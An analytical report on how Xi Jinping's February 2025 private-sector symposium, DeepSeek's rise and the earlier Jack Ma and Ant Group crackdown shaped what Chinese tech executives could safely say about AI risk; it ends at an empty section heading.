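# DeepSeek, Xi Jinping's February 2025 symposium with private entrepreneurs, and what Chinese technology executives could say about AI risk

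## Why were Chinese technology founders cautious in public before 2025?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that builds large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The investor Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023. It releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. In early 2025 it became known worldwide for making strong models at unusually low cost.

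On 17 February 2025 Liang and other private entrepreneurs met Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, at a symposium in Beijing. Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce group Alibaba, also attended. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, noted that many observers took his reappearance as a signal that the government was moving from strict regulation of private firms towards support. It is harder to tell whether executives could also say more, especially about catastrophic risk, which here means the risk that AI causes mass death, large-scale disaster or a permanent loss of human control, and does not include job losses or harmful content. To judge whether anything changed in 2025, we need to know what founders had been wary of before, and a speech that Ma gave in 2020 is the obvious place to start.

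### Jack Ma's speech and what followed

Ma spoke on 24 October 2020 at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai. He had left Alibaba's board at the start of that month, but he still controlled Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate behind the payment service Alipay. Ant was about to sell shares to the public in Shanghai and Hong Kong. At about $37 billion, it would have been the largest share listing in history, as Ma told the audience.

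A full English translation is on Interconnected, a blog by Kevin Xu. Ma began by saying that he had been torn about whether to speak, but would speak freely because he was more or less retired and the forum was unofficial. He then criticized the Basel Accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. He called them a "seniors club" and said they were medicine for Europe's old and overcomplicated financial systems, and wrong for China, whose problem was that it hardly had a financial system yet. He said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral, when they should have been using big data to judge who was creditworthy, which was Ant's line of business. He was harshest about regulators. He said they were good at intervening but bad at watching an industry develop, compared their approach to running an airport by the rules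 for a railway station, and accused them of removing all risk from their own departments while leaving the economy exposed. He quoted Xi twice in support, so he presumably thought he was still within the limits of acceptable criticism.

Two days later, Caixin published a piece critical of Ma, *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020). On 2 November, four financial regulators, including the central bank, summoned Ma, Ant's chairman Eric Jing and its chief executive Simon Hu for a joint talk, according to China Daily's *Ant Group's IPO suspended*. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant halted the Hong Kong listing as well. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* cites regulatory grounds, namely the summons itself and changes in financial technology regulation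 that might leave Ant unable to meet the listing conditions. Fortune (2020) reported that day that regulators had warned Ant it would face the same capital and leverage restrictions as a bank.

It is less certain than people usually suggest that the speech caused the suspension. Zhai, Zhu and Leng (2020), in *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth*, a reconstruction for Reuters, traced the suspension to the speech. Nine days after the suspension, Fortune (2020) called that the conventional wisdom and relayed Reuters' reporting that people close to Ma had tried to get him to tone the speech down and that senior financial officials were furious. But the central bank had wanted since 2018 to regulate Ant as a financial holding company. Ant called itself a technology company while drawing about nine-tenths of its revenue from financial services, and Chinese bankers and officials gave financial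 stability as their reason for stepping in. Regulators therefore had a case for acting that did not depend on the speech, but they had had it for two years and acted ten days after Ma spoke. The evidence supports only a modest conclusion, that tighter rules were probably coming anyway and the speech probably affected when they came and how strict they were.

The distinction hardly mattered to other founders. They had seen Jack Ma criticise regulators in public and, within a fortnight, lose what would have been the biggest stock market listing in history.

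The case then widened into a campaign. *Xi's Messages From Private Enterprise Symposium*, by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, sums up the campaign's aim in the official phrase of the time, curbing the "disorderly expansion of capital". In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its dominant position. In July 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data rules. Between the two fines, the government restricted for-profit tutoring and cut the hours that children could spend on online games. According to RIETI, the rules on platforms and cram schools, together with tougher antitrust enforcement, caused anxiety in the market and drained private firms of vitality. At most of the companies affected, the founder had given no speech like the one at the Bund, so staying quiet did not necessarily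 keep a company safe.

Ma made no public appearance between late October 2020 and January 2021. Official pressure may not have been the only reason, since investors and Alibaba employees had lost a great deal of money on the stalled listing. A year after he disappeared from public view, he made a low-key trip to Europe, which Dawn's *Jack Ma, Trump and Xi* (2021) described as his first tentative steps back onto the global stage. His speeches were still rare enough in December 2024 that one promoting AI made a headline, *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown* (Chen, 2024).

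### Guessing at an unwritten line

No regulator had published a rule against comparing banks to pawnshops, so Ma had to guess whether officials would tolerate it, and he guessed wrong. Chinese journalists have faced this kind of uncertainty for much longer, and the best accounts of how it works come from studies of them.

*Pressing Back* (Hassid, 2010), a dissertation based on 14 months of fieldwork, describes a Chinese press that is seldom censored before publication. The Party's propaganda department judges coverage afterwards, sometimes weeks or months later, and keeps the limits so vague that its decisions can surprise editors with decades of experience. Hassid calls this a "regime of uncertainty". It works without jailing many journalists. About thirty were in jail at the time, out of more than 173,000 registered (under 0.02%). Most reporters respond by staying well short of where the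 limits might be. A few report close to the limits, which they call playing "edge ball", after the table-tennis shot that just clips the edge of the table.

In 2002, in ChinaFile's *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, Perry Link, a scholar of Chinese literature, explained why unexplained arrests make so many people cautious. If the police arrest a scholar for a known reason, others who have not done the same thing carry on as before. But if nobody knows the reason, it could be anything, including their own work, so many of them pull back. Link describes a young professor who cancelled a research trip to China after two such arrests, although she studied the Tang dynasty, which fell in 907. She did not think her topic would cause trouble, but cancelled because she could not tell what would.

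In a later interview, The Wire China's *Perry Link on Living with the Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2025), Link insisted that the Party controls public expression, which is different from controlling opinion. So an executive who never mentions catastrophic risk in public may be indifferent to it, or may discuss it only with friends.

In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) asked why most Chinese journalists and lawyers stay in line when administrative punishment, prison and violence touch far fewer than 1% of them. Part of their answer is control parables, which they define as "stories about transgression that counsel caution and restrict political possibilities" (quoted in the course notes *Week 13*). Somebody crosses a line and suffers for it, and the people who retell the story add a moral about where the line was. The authorities don't have to supply that moral, because colleagues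 often do, largely by speculation. An ambiguous new regulation can also start a parable. The moral can vary with the teller, since some parables encourage people to take a risk.

Ma's story fits the description of a control parable, but Stern and Hassid studied journalists and lawyers, so applying their idea to billionaires is an extension. The parables are also hard to observe, because the government watches the internet closely and few people want to discuss crackdowns there. The claim that Ma's fate quietened other founders is plausible, but it therefore rests mostly on timing and incentives rather than on a measured effect.

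Uncertainty about what is permitted can arise without anyone planning it. *Politics at the Boundary* (2012), an essay based on the experiences of Chinese lawyers, journalists and leaders of non-governmental organisations, describes some well-policed forbidden zones and, beyond them, officials who disagree about what they can tolerate. It is hard to determine whether the resulting mixed signals are deliberate, but either way they help the authorities contain dissent and keep their options open with little effort.

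Beijing can be clear when it wants to be. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang classified by clarity 4,923 directives that the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Party's Central Office issued between 1978 and 2017. Ang scored each directive using a list of 184 indicative words, and an algorithm set the thresholds between the types.

| Type | What the directive does | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
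| Grey | Leaves open what people may do, or invites experiment | 23% | 1979 guidelines on rural collective enterprises |
| Black | Clearly endorses something | 20% | 1984 guidelines backing those enterprises |
| Red | Clearly forbids something | 14% | 2011 cap on national water use |
| Neutral | Handles routine business | 43% | Notices of meetings and new committees |

Clear directives, black and red together, outnumbered grey ones overall, but the shares varied by field. New industries, which include e-commerce and AI, had the highest grey share, at 59%. In Xi's first five years that share was 71%, and none of the field's directives were red. Banking and securities had one of the highest red shares, at 27%. Ant belonged to both fields. Ma had built an online shopping company in a field where most directives were grey, and he could easily have assumed that the same tolerance would extend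 to finance and to speeches about it.

Ang's and Link's accounts are in tension, because grey directives encouraged local officials to try things, while the vagueness Link describes makes people hold back. The difference probably lies in the consequences of guessing wrong. Ang observes that Xi's anti-corruption campaign left many officials preferring to do nothing rather than take an initiative that might get them in trouble, even as the share of grey directives reached its peak. The data on these directives stop in 2017, before the campaign against technology firms, and cover orders to the bureaucracy, so they don't directly measure what a founder could say.

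### Three kinds of latitude

Three kinds of latitude can change separately, though talk of a crackdown, or of its end, tends to conflate them. Latitude to run a business is the freedom to invest, list shares and launch products without officials stepping in. Latitude to criticise policy is the ability to say in public that a rule or a regulator is wrong without expecting punishment. Latitude to speak of AI's dangers is the ability to discuss catastrophic risk in public without expecting punishment. Used alone, "latitude" here refers to speech.

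Chinese newspapers gained commercial freedom without gaining political freedom. Under Mao the state controlled both their money and their content. After the reforms of the late 1970s, as Hassid recounts, they could sell advertising and compete for readers. The number of titles rose from 188 in 1980 to 1,938 in 2007, and advertising revenue in the news business went from nothing to $18 billion in 2005. But the Party kept the power to appoint and remove the top editors of most papers, and its propaganda department could block stories that readers wanted. In the summer of 2008 Hassid was having coffee with a prominent journalist when her boss called to say that a rival had broken the corruption story she had spent weeks on, and that the department had now banned any further coverage. She shrugged. Another paper, *Southern Weekend*, had won a large readership with its investigations, but lost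 two-thirds of its circulation after new staff replaced its boldest editors in 2003 and 2004.

A government that needs investment has good reason to let technology founders list shares and borrow again, but that need is not a reason to let them attack regulators. Ma's speech of December 2024 is consistent with this, because a founder can promote AI in public without having regained any room to criticise.

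It is harder to judge how risky it was for a founder to speak about AI's dangers. A founder can warn about a technology without criticising policy or blaming any official, and if the leadership has voiced the same worry, the warning may even sound loyal. But if the government is promoting AI as a national priority, the same warning may sound like doubt about its plans. Ma's story is a poor guide to how it would be taken. He complained that regulators were too cautious, and that reducing risk to zero was often the biggest risk of all, while a founder who says that AI could slip out of human control is arguing nearly the opposite. If the lesson of Ma's story is only that businessmen should not attack regulators for being too cautious, that founder has nothing to fear from it. But the lesson could also be that famous businessmen should not lecture in public on how the state handles risk, and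 if Link is right about how vagueness affects people, a careful founder would have followed that broader lesson.

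## What happened at the February 2025 symposium, and how did DeepSeek come to be there?

Liang Wenfeng rarely spoke in public before January 2025, so he seldom had to judge what was safe to say. According to Business Recorder, he had given two interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, and otherwise stayed mostly out of sight. Then, within four weeks, he attended meetings with China's premier and with Xi.

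### From R1 to an invitation

Around noon on 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering). The newsletter Geopolitechs judged that it could match OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose full version had been released about a month earlier. That afternoon Liang went to Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions on a draft of the Government Work Report, the cabinet's yearly statement of its plans.

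Nine people spoke at Li's meeting, including a director of the Bank of China, a deputy director of the National Library, two robotics experts and a world champion gymnast. Liang was the only one from a company that builds large language models. State television's report, which Geopolitechs translated, summarized the nine speeches together in a few lines about hard-won achievements and suggestions for the year ahead, so it does not show what Liang told the premier. Another founder of a large language model company, Yan Junjie of MiniMax, took part in the equivalent meeting a year later, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*.

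Li's meeting took place on the afternoon of R1's release, so the invitation must have gone out before the public had seen the model and can't have been a response to DeepSeek's later worldwide success. People in the industry already knew DeepSeek for cheap and inventive models, and some called it "the Pinduoduo of AI", after the discount shopping company. That reputation is the likeliest reason for the invitation, though no official has explained it. Yam and Ha (2025), in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, a report for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, suggested that government ties could explain how a startup with 1 million yuan (about $138,000) became a global challenger in two years. DeepSeek may have had other ties, but the meeting with Li came too late to have helped with R1.

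A week later, on Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app topped the app charts ahead of ChatGPT, and investors sold technology shares. Yam and Ha put the loss at about $1 trillion across global stock markets. *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025), published in Fortune, explained that DeepSeek seemed to have matched American models on a much smaller budget, which cast doubt on the idea that the future of AI lay in expensive proprietary systems. The excitement centred on a training cost of $5.5 million, which DeepSeek had disclosed earlier. Geopolitechs had warned a week before the crash that this was only a small part of the expense DeepSeek faced, since larger models would need far more computing power and the company was already short of chips.

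Officials and state media soon began promoting DeepSeek. On 22 January, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (Hangzhou government, 2025), published on an official website of the company's home city, described it as a rising star. On the day of the crash, the state broadcaster's English-language channel, CGTN, ran Zhao's (2025) profile of Liang, *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, with a picture of him speaking at Li's meeting. The provincial government was slower to involve him, or perhaps he was less interested. Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, met local firms on 13 February to discuss technology policy, apparently without DeepSeek. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the company might have seen little to gain from the provincial government, because it lacked computing power, which depended on how many advanced chips China could make.

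By mid-February the public saw DeepSeek as a national champion, a firm that carries the country's standing in an industry. Da Silva's BBC article *What does Jack Ma's return to the spotlight mean?* reported a wave of national pride that had spread to the financial markets. The electric carmaker BYD was building DeepSeek's model into its products, and the internet companies Tencent and Baidu were offering it alongside their own. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong, had risen 28% since the start of the year.

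DeepSeek was not the only cause of that rise. It is not publicly traded, and Bloomberg's *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025) quoted Goldman Sachs as crediting R1 together with other new Chinese models. Alibaba's gains came partly from its own AI models and a deal with Apple. Gordon, writing the day after the symposium, still listed DeepSeek among the "up-and-comers" and reserved the heading "National champions" for established firms such as Huawei and BYD.

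### Who was in the room

News of the symposium leaked on 14 February, when Reuters reported that Xi was calling in leading technology executives, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's Xinhua News Agency Reports Attendance at Symposium... No Specific Details Provided*. Speculation about the guest list helped push Alibaba's shares to their highest level since 2022.

The official account is *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua. According to Xinhua, the symposium was presided over by Wang Huning, who chairs the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory body, though some foreign reports said Xi presided. Premier Li and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also attended. Six entrepreneurs spoke, then Xi gave his speech, and Wang closed by telling everyone to study and carry out what Xi had said.

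The six speakers were:

- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei (telecoms equipment, phones and chips)
- Wang Chuanfu of BYD (electric cars)
- Liu Yonghao of New Hope (animal feed and farming)
- Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor (chips)
- Wang Xingxing of Unitree (robots)
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi (phones and, more recently, cars)

Several of these companies use or develop AI, but none was known mainly for language models. Xinhua reported only that the six speakers had offered insights and suggestions on developing the private sector. It did not publish their speeches or summarise them individually, so the public has no way of knowing whether any of them raised AI.

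Neither Liang nor Jack Ma is on Xinhua's list of speakers. State television showed both men at the symposium, and CGTN (2025) identified them in the footage, along with Tencent's Pony Ma. Bloomberg counted Jack Ma among the business representatives Xi had listened to, and Asia Business Daily reported that each attendee gave remarks. Xinhua's account is more likely to be right, because it gives the number of speakers and names them all. So Liang, who had addressed the premier in January, apparently only listened in February, when most of the audience took careful notes.

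RIETI counted 31 entrepreneurs at the symposium. Five of the six speakers came from what it calls hard tech, fields such as chips, robots and new energy. Five of the guests were born after 1980, five had companies in Hangzhou, and none represented property development, which was in a deep slump. An economist at China Galaxy Securities told Yicai that technology founders made up a larger share of the guests than at the November 2018 symposium (*China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years*).

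Liang fitted this guest list in almost every respect. He was 39, his company was in Hangzhou, and it worked in a field where the United States was trying to hold China back. RIETI took his presence as proof that Beijing had made AI a core part of national strategy. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* offers a more immediate reason, that confidence among private businesses was still weak after the regulatory campaign and Xi hoped to build on a run of good news from the private sector. DeepSeek was the most recent good news and probably the best. Beijing also needed good news about the economy, because consumers were spending less than it had hoped, property was in trouble, and President Trump had just put a 10% tariff on Chinese goods. None of these reasons depends on what Liang thought about AI's dangers, or on whether he had views on them.

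### What Xi said

Xinhua published a summary of Xi's speech on the day of the symposium. Six months later, on 15 August, the Party journal Qiushi published a much fuller text, though it describes this as the "main part" of the speech. *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (Pekingnology, 2025) provides an English translation.

Xi began by reassuring the entrepreneurs. He recalled supporting private business in the provinces where he had worked, and said the Party's basic policies towards the private sector "cannot be changed, and they will not be changed". These policies commit the Party to developing state-owned firms as well as encouraging, supporting and guiding private ones.

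The rest of the speech had three parts. In the first, Xi argued that private firms had excellent prospects. He said they made up more than 92% of all enterprises and provided over 80% of urban jobs. He admitted that some were struggling and listed causes including technological change, pressure on exporters, reckless diversification and local officials' failure to carry out supportive policies. But he called the difficulties local, temporary and solvable, and told companies to align their thinking and actions with the Central Committee's view of the situation.

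The second part had five points on what the authorities should do for business, and the third had five on what business should do.

| Part | Subject | What Xi called for |
|---|---|---|
| Support for firms | Market access | Remove barriers to markets and resources, ease borrowing, and let capable private firms lead national research projects |
| Support for firms | Unpaid bills | Make government bodies and state-owned firms pay what they owe |
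| Support for firms | Legal rights | Protect lawful interests and curb arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures, but still punish illegal conduct |
| Support for firms | Relief policies | Deliver the help already promised and treat similar firms equally |
| Support for firms | Officials and business | Keep relations "cordial" and "clean", with candid dealings and no bribes |
| Duties of firms | Patriotism | Love the country, be grateful for the Party's policies, and build stronger companies |
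| Duties of firms | High-quality development | Concentrate on the core business and innovate independently |
| Duties of firms | Governance | Regulate shareholders' behaviour, strengthen internal oversight and risk prevention, and train successors |
| Duties of firms | Lawful conduct | Obey the law and hold correct values |
| Duties of firms | Social responsibility | Look after workers and the environment, give to charity, and step forward in a crisis |

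The speech does not mention AI safety. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the Qiushi text, in Xinhua's summary, or in the Chinese original of that summary, which Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* includes alongside an English version. Xi discussed technology as something for private firms to develop and as a source of pressure on older industries. His one call for risk prevention was part of his advice on corporate governance, alongside shareholders and internal oversight.

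There is nothing about freedom to speak in public either, although four passages come close enough to be worth checking.

The call to make "anything not forbidden is permitted" a reality, which looks the most promising at first sight, is about access to markets. A founder who took it literally might conclude that warnings about AI were fine, since no rule banned them, but Xi was talking about the negative list, which sets out the industries that companies may not enter freely. The Chinese phrase, which China Information News (2025) printed in a summary of the Qiushi text, is *feijin jiru*, roughly "if it isn't forbidden, you may enter".

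Xi also said that entrepreneurs should deal candidly with officials, which leaves an executive some room to raise a worry about AI with a ministry. But the remark comes in a passage about preventing bribery, and it concerns conversations with officials, which are very different from a conference speech like the one Ma gave in 2020.

The other two passages lean towards allowing less open disagreement. One is an instruction to bring thinking into line with the Central Committee's on the economy and the international situation. In the other, Xi complains about "discordant voices" in society on the private economy. He meant people who were hostile to private business, so the passage offered entrepreneurs protection from other people's speech but no new freedom to speak themselves. On the day of the symposium, the Supreme People's Court published six model cases on protecting companies' reputations.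 Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* linked the cases to past smears against private firms and their owners.

Xi may have said something about AI in a passage that Qiushi left out, or in conversation with the guests. If so, the 31 entrepreneurs would know more than other executives, who had only the published text and the pictures. For the first six months, the only text was the summary. If the symposium changed what those other executives felt able to say about AI, they had no published text on the subject to rely on.

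### Reading the pictures

The text said so little about individual companies that commentators studied the photographs and video as soon as state media released them, and some drew seating charts to work out which companies Beijing favoured most. Ren and Wang Chuanfu sat directly opposite Xi, in what Shepparton News called seats of honour. Ma was also in the front row. Geopolitechs seems to place Liang there as well, but its wording is ambiguous.

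The China analyst Bill Bishop thought that Ma's seat and his handshake with Xi were clear signs that Ma had returned to official favour. Others whom da Silva cited were less sure, because Ma had not spoken and Chinese media gave his attendance little coverage. Those are fair reasons to doubt that his return was complete. Still, the organisers would not have seated him in front of Xi by accident, and state television could easily have kept him out of the broadcast. His presence is good evidence that the leadership no longer wanted him out of sight, and Liang's presence is good evidence that it wanted Liang to be seen. Inferring a ranking of companies from who sat in which row takes more guesswork.

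Absences are even harder to interpret. Baidu, the search company that had been one of China's best-known AI developers, lost $2.4 billion in market value that day after nobody spotted its founder, Robin Li, in the footage, according to DealStreetAsia's *Baidu shares slide amid speculation after founder misses meeting with Xi*. The founder of the online retailer JD.com was also missing, and Silicon UK's *China President Xi Meets With Top Tech Leaders* reported that the company's shares fell more than 3%. Investors evidently believed that a missing founder was out of favour. But nobody outside knew why Li was absent, and Capital Brief noted that Baidu's shares had started falling the week before, when it announced that it would connect its search engine to DeepSeek's model. CNN (2025) also had to correct a story that wrongly included Li among the guests.

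Investors' reaction to the people who did attend was no clearer. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares closed down 1.53% on the day of Ma's return, according to an automated summary at Caixin (2025), perhaps because investors had already bought shares on rumours of it. They rose later in the week, but by then Alibaba had also published better results than analysts expected.

Official favour may also not last, even when it is genuine. Yicai called the symposium the first of its kind since 2018, but Xi had also met business leaders, including the heads of state-owned firms and foreign investors, on 21 July 2020. He praised the entrepreneurial spirit then too, and promised to protect businesses through the pandemic. Ma gave his Bund speech three months later.

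## What did the symposium permit, and what did it ask in return?

Founders could judge Xi's 2025 promises by what followed his earlier ones. On 1 November 2018 he told another symposium of private entrepreneurs in Beijing that the Party would keep supporting them, and the campaign against technology companies began two years later.

### The 2018 symposium and its sequel

The 2018 symposium took place during a trade dispute with the United States, when private firms were losing confidence and commentators were asking whether the state was pushing them aside. According to Geopolitechs, ten entrepreneurs spoke, compared with six in 2025, and Xi often broke in to discuss their points. He assured them that neither the private economy's role nor the policies supporting it had changed. He also called private entrepreneurs "our own people", a phrase that circulated widely afterwards.

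His practical promises were close to those he made in 2025.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Large cuts, including to value-added tax | No separate point |
| Borrowing | Change how officials assess banks, and open more sources of finance | Make borrowing easier and cheaper |
| Unpaid bills | Large firms and government departments should stop paying late | Government bodies and state-owned firms should pay what they owe |
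| Market access | Remove barriers, and let private firms take part in reforming state-owned ones | Remove barriers, and let private firms lead national research projects |
| Law enforcement | Investigators should distinguish offences from legitimate business | Officials should curb arbitrary fines and inspections, but no firm may escape punishment for breaking the law |
| Duties of entrepreneurs | Patriotism, lawful conduct, innovation, contribution to society | The same, plus better corporate governance and a focus on the core business |

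Unpaid bills are on both lists, so the 2018 instructions had evidently not solved the problem. But the government acted on several of the earlier promises. Geopolitechs lists large tax cuts in 2019, more credit for small firms and efforts to clear the state's debts to private companies.

Two years and two days after the 2018 symposium, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing. This did not strictly break any of Xi's promises. He had offered cheaper credit, lower taxes and fairer treatment, none of which barred regulators from tightening the rules on finance, data or market dominance. Founders who took "our own people" to mean that regulators would leave them alone had assumed more than he said.

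The precedent probably made executives more cautious about speech than about business. A company that expects favour to last three years can still borrow, list its shares or launch a product in that time. A controversial remark stays risky for longer, because anyone can dig up the recording after official favour ends. If an executive put the chance of a reversal at 20% a year, for example, the chance of favour lasting five years would be about one in three (0.8^5). An executive who remembered 2018 would have had trouble defending a yearly chance near zero.

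An AI founder could reasonably object that the campaign mostly hit online platforms, tutoring companies and games, while Beijing wanted more from makers of chips and robots. That may have reassured some of the guests in 2025. But Ang's data on central directives suggest that internet companies had once looked safe too.

We also can't conclude much yet from the time since the 2025 symposium. By early December 2026, less than 22 months had passed. At the same point after the 2018 symposium, in the summer of 2020, Ant was still preparing to list and Ma had not yet given his speech.

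### What the courts protected

On the day of the 2025 symposium, the Supreme People's Court published six model cases on corporate reputation, in which courts restricted what people could say about companies. The cases are the closest thing to an official text on speech from that day.

*Top court steps up protection of firms' reputation rights* (Cao, 2025) describes a case in which a media group asked a drinks company whether it planned to lay people off. The company answered "not at the moment", but the media group then published an article claiming that the company was cutting 20% of its staff. The article spread widely, the company sued, and the court ordered the media group to apologize and pay compensation.

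Rödl & Partner's *How to protect the corporate reputation in current information age* (2025), a law firm's guide for managers, covers the other cases. In one, the court held that derogatory remarks about a company's founder infringed the company's own reputation. In another, a professional car reviewer had criticised a manufacturer and its cars without testing them. The court held that the reviewer's expertise created a higher duty of care than an ordinary customer would have, and ordered an apology and damages. Courts could also act before a trial, as one did when it told two food businesses to stop conduct likely to infringe other firms' rights.

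The rulings helped founders, because anyone who spread lies about DeepSeek or Liang online now had more reason to expect a lawsuit. But they gave founders no new protection for their own statements, and the ruling about the car reviewer could be used against an AI executive who called a competitor's model dangerous without having tested it. China's law on unfair competition already bars companies from spreading false or misleading information that damages a competitor's reputation. A general warning that AI could escape human control names no company, so neither the rulings nor that law would obviously apply to it.

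The Supreme People's Court addressed the treatment of private firms several times in 2025. At one meeting, it called for action on unpaid bills and on officials who pursue companies outside their own region, and for stronger protection of reputations, according to China Daily's *SPC discusses legal measures to promote private economy development* (2025). In May it told judges to treat firms equally regardless of ownership, while still punishing violations, according to its *SPC releases guidelines on adjudication of enterprise-related cases* (2025). It issued another 25 articles of guidance in August (China Daily, 2025). In November it published four cases involving private firms to show that judges should promptly correct wrongful rulings, which China Daily's *SPC strengthens legal protection for private firms* (2025) described as a signal about the rule of law.

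This follow-up makes it harder to dismiss the symposium as a gesture, but the symposium did not loosen limits on speech. When the planning agency and the top court marked the first anniversary of the new law on private business in May 2026, the case they highlighted was that of a micro-blogger penalized for damaging a company's reputation online, according to China Daily's *Firms' lawful rights upheld* (2026). Some of these defendants had published falsehoods, and courts in many countries would have ruled against them. Still, the rulings are likely to make people more careful about publishing bad news about companies, including layoffs, and Rödl & Partner thought the judgment on the drinks company would deter online media.

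### The Private Economy Promotion Law

The new law was the Private Economy Promotion Law, the country's first basic law devoted to private business. Work on it began before the symposium. NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy*, from a site that tracks China's legislature, shows that the State Council opened a draft to public comment in October 2024 and that lawmakers first discussed it in December. Later on the day of the symposium, the legislature's leaders proposed a second reading for the following week. Lawmakers adopted the law on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. The National Development and Reform Commission (2025), China's planning agency, nevertheless told its local offices that the law was a landmark step in carrying out Xi's speech.

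At a State Council Information Office (2025) press conference in May, the vice minister of justice, Wang Zhenjiang, said private firms needed a law because they had difficulty competing fairly, raising money and protecting their rights. He attributed these difficulties partly to the failure to carry out existing policies properly. Xinhua's *China bolsters legal protection for private enterprises under new law* (2025) reported that he also named excessive inspections among their long-standing complaints.

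The law addresses each of these complaints. The legal scholar Wang Liming (2025) argues in *民營經濟促進法* ("Private Economy Promotion Law") that the law strengthens protection of entrepreneurs' property, personal rights and freedom to run their businesses. The law (2025) also requires government bodies and state-owned companies to pay private suppliers on time.

Its provisions on enforcement are the most detailed. Frank Chen, in *China's new private sector law takes aim at 'profit-driven' enforcement*, reported that it bans officials from targeting private firms for profit and that lawmakers added clauses on enforcement across regional boundaries. Horsley (2025), in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, picks out several more:

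- Article 12 makes private firms equally eligible for the state's support policies.
- Article 45 bars officials from applying new rules on private firms retroactively.
- Article 61 forbids unlawful fees, fines and other charges.
- Articles 71 to 73 provide for personal sanctions against officials who treat private firms unlawfully.

None of the law's 78 articles protects an executive who criticises policy or warns about a technology. Two provisions concern speech. One requires officials to listen to the opinions of firms and trade associations when they write rules that affect business, which could help an AI company that wants to raise a safety concern with a ministry. The other forbids people to insult or defame private firms and their owners online, which limits what others can say about an executive.

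Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law at Yale, doubts that the law will change much even for business. The final version added language to more than half of the articles in the December draft, but Horsley thinks it mostly restates rules that officials had failed to follow. Lawmakers reportedly considered making the State Council and local governments report regularly on their support for private firms, then dropped the idea. That leaves firms mainly with complaints and lawsuits, and many would rather not sue a regulator they will have to deal with again. Caixin Global's *China's New Law for Private Business Needs Judicial Teeth* (2025) adds that the law's standards are less clear than those of older laws and that courts have no experience enforcing it.

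The law would probably not have stopped the campaign of 2020 to 2022. Ant had not yet listed when regulators changed the rules, so a ban on retroactive rules would have helped it little. The new law gives private firms no exemption from antitrust rules, so Alibaba could still have faced its fine. Horsley points out that tutoring companies could not have claimed compensation for the July 2021 order that forced them to become non-profits and wiped out billions of dollars in market value. The law compensates firms in some cases when the state breaks a specific commitment, but apparently not when it changes a general policy. China has promised foreign investors wider protection in more than 150 treaties.

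### Investment and confidence

Official figures show a steep fall in fixed-asset investment, which is spending on things such as buildings and machinery. Private firms might have been expected to invest more if the symposium and the law had restored their confidence.

| Period (change on a year earlier) | All investment | Private | State-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −3.8% | −6.4% | −2.5% |
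| January to April 2026 | −1.6% | −5.2% | +2.5% |
| January to October 2026 | −8.1% | −11.4% | −4.0% |

The first row comes from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Investment in Fixed Assets in 2025*, the second from its *Investment in Fixed Assets from January to April 2026*, and the third from a bureau table that the finance site 中金在线 reprinted in *2026年1—10月份全国固定资产投资基本情况* (2026). The decline in private investment eased to 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Investment in Fixed Assets from January to March 2026*, but then sped up.

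Low confidence is only one possible cause. Yu (2026), in *China's Fixed-Asset Investment Decline Deepens*, blames the property slump and a shortage of money for infrastructure. Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026) reported that the bureau's spokesperson, Fu Linghui, attributed the fall to a new stage of economic development and to industrial restructuring. State-controlled investment also began falling during 2026, so some of the decline was not specific to private firms.

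Still, property does not explain all of the fall in private investment. Excluding real estate development, private investment fell 7.8%, compared with 5.1% for all investment, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' October release (2026). The symposium and the law did not bring about a recovery, though investment might have fallen further without them.

Other indicators look better. Private firms' foreign trade grew by 20.1% in the first ten months of 2026, about as fast as the country's trade overall. In October the index of manufacturers' expectations for their own business was 53.4, and a reading above 50 means optimists outnumber pessimists. But the main index of manufacturing activity was 49.3, just below 50. Both indexes cover state-owned as well as private firms, so they are a poor measure of how safe private entrepreneurs feel.

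Investment did grow in some industries that Beijing favoured, by 4% in high technology and 20.5% in information services. Worldwide demand for AI could have produced much of that growth without Xi's help. Still, an AI founder in late 2026 had good reason to feel more secure about business than a property developer or a private school owner did.

Officials evidently thought that private firms in general still needed encouragement. In a report for Yicai, *国家统计局答一财：客观理性看待投资降幅扩大*, Zhu Yanran (2026) quotes Fu promising in November to keep stimulating private investment. Earlier that month the planning agency had held another meeting with private companies.

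### The conditions of favour

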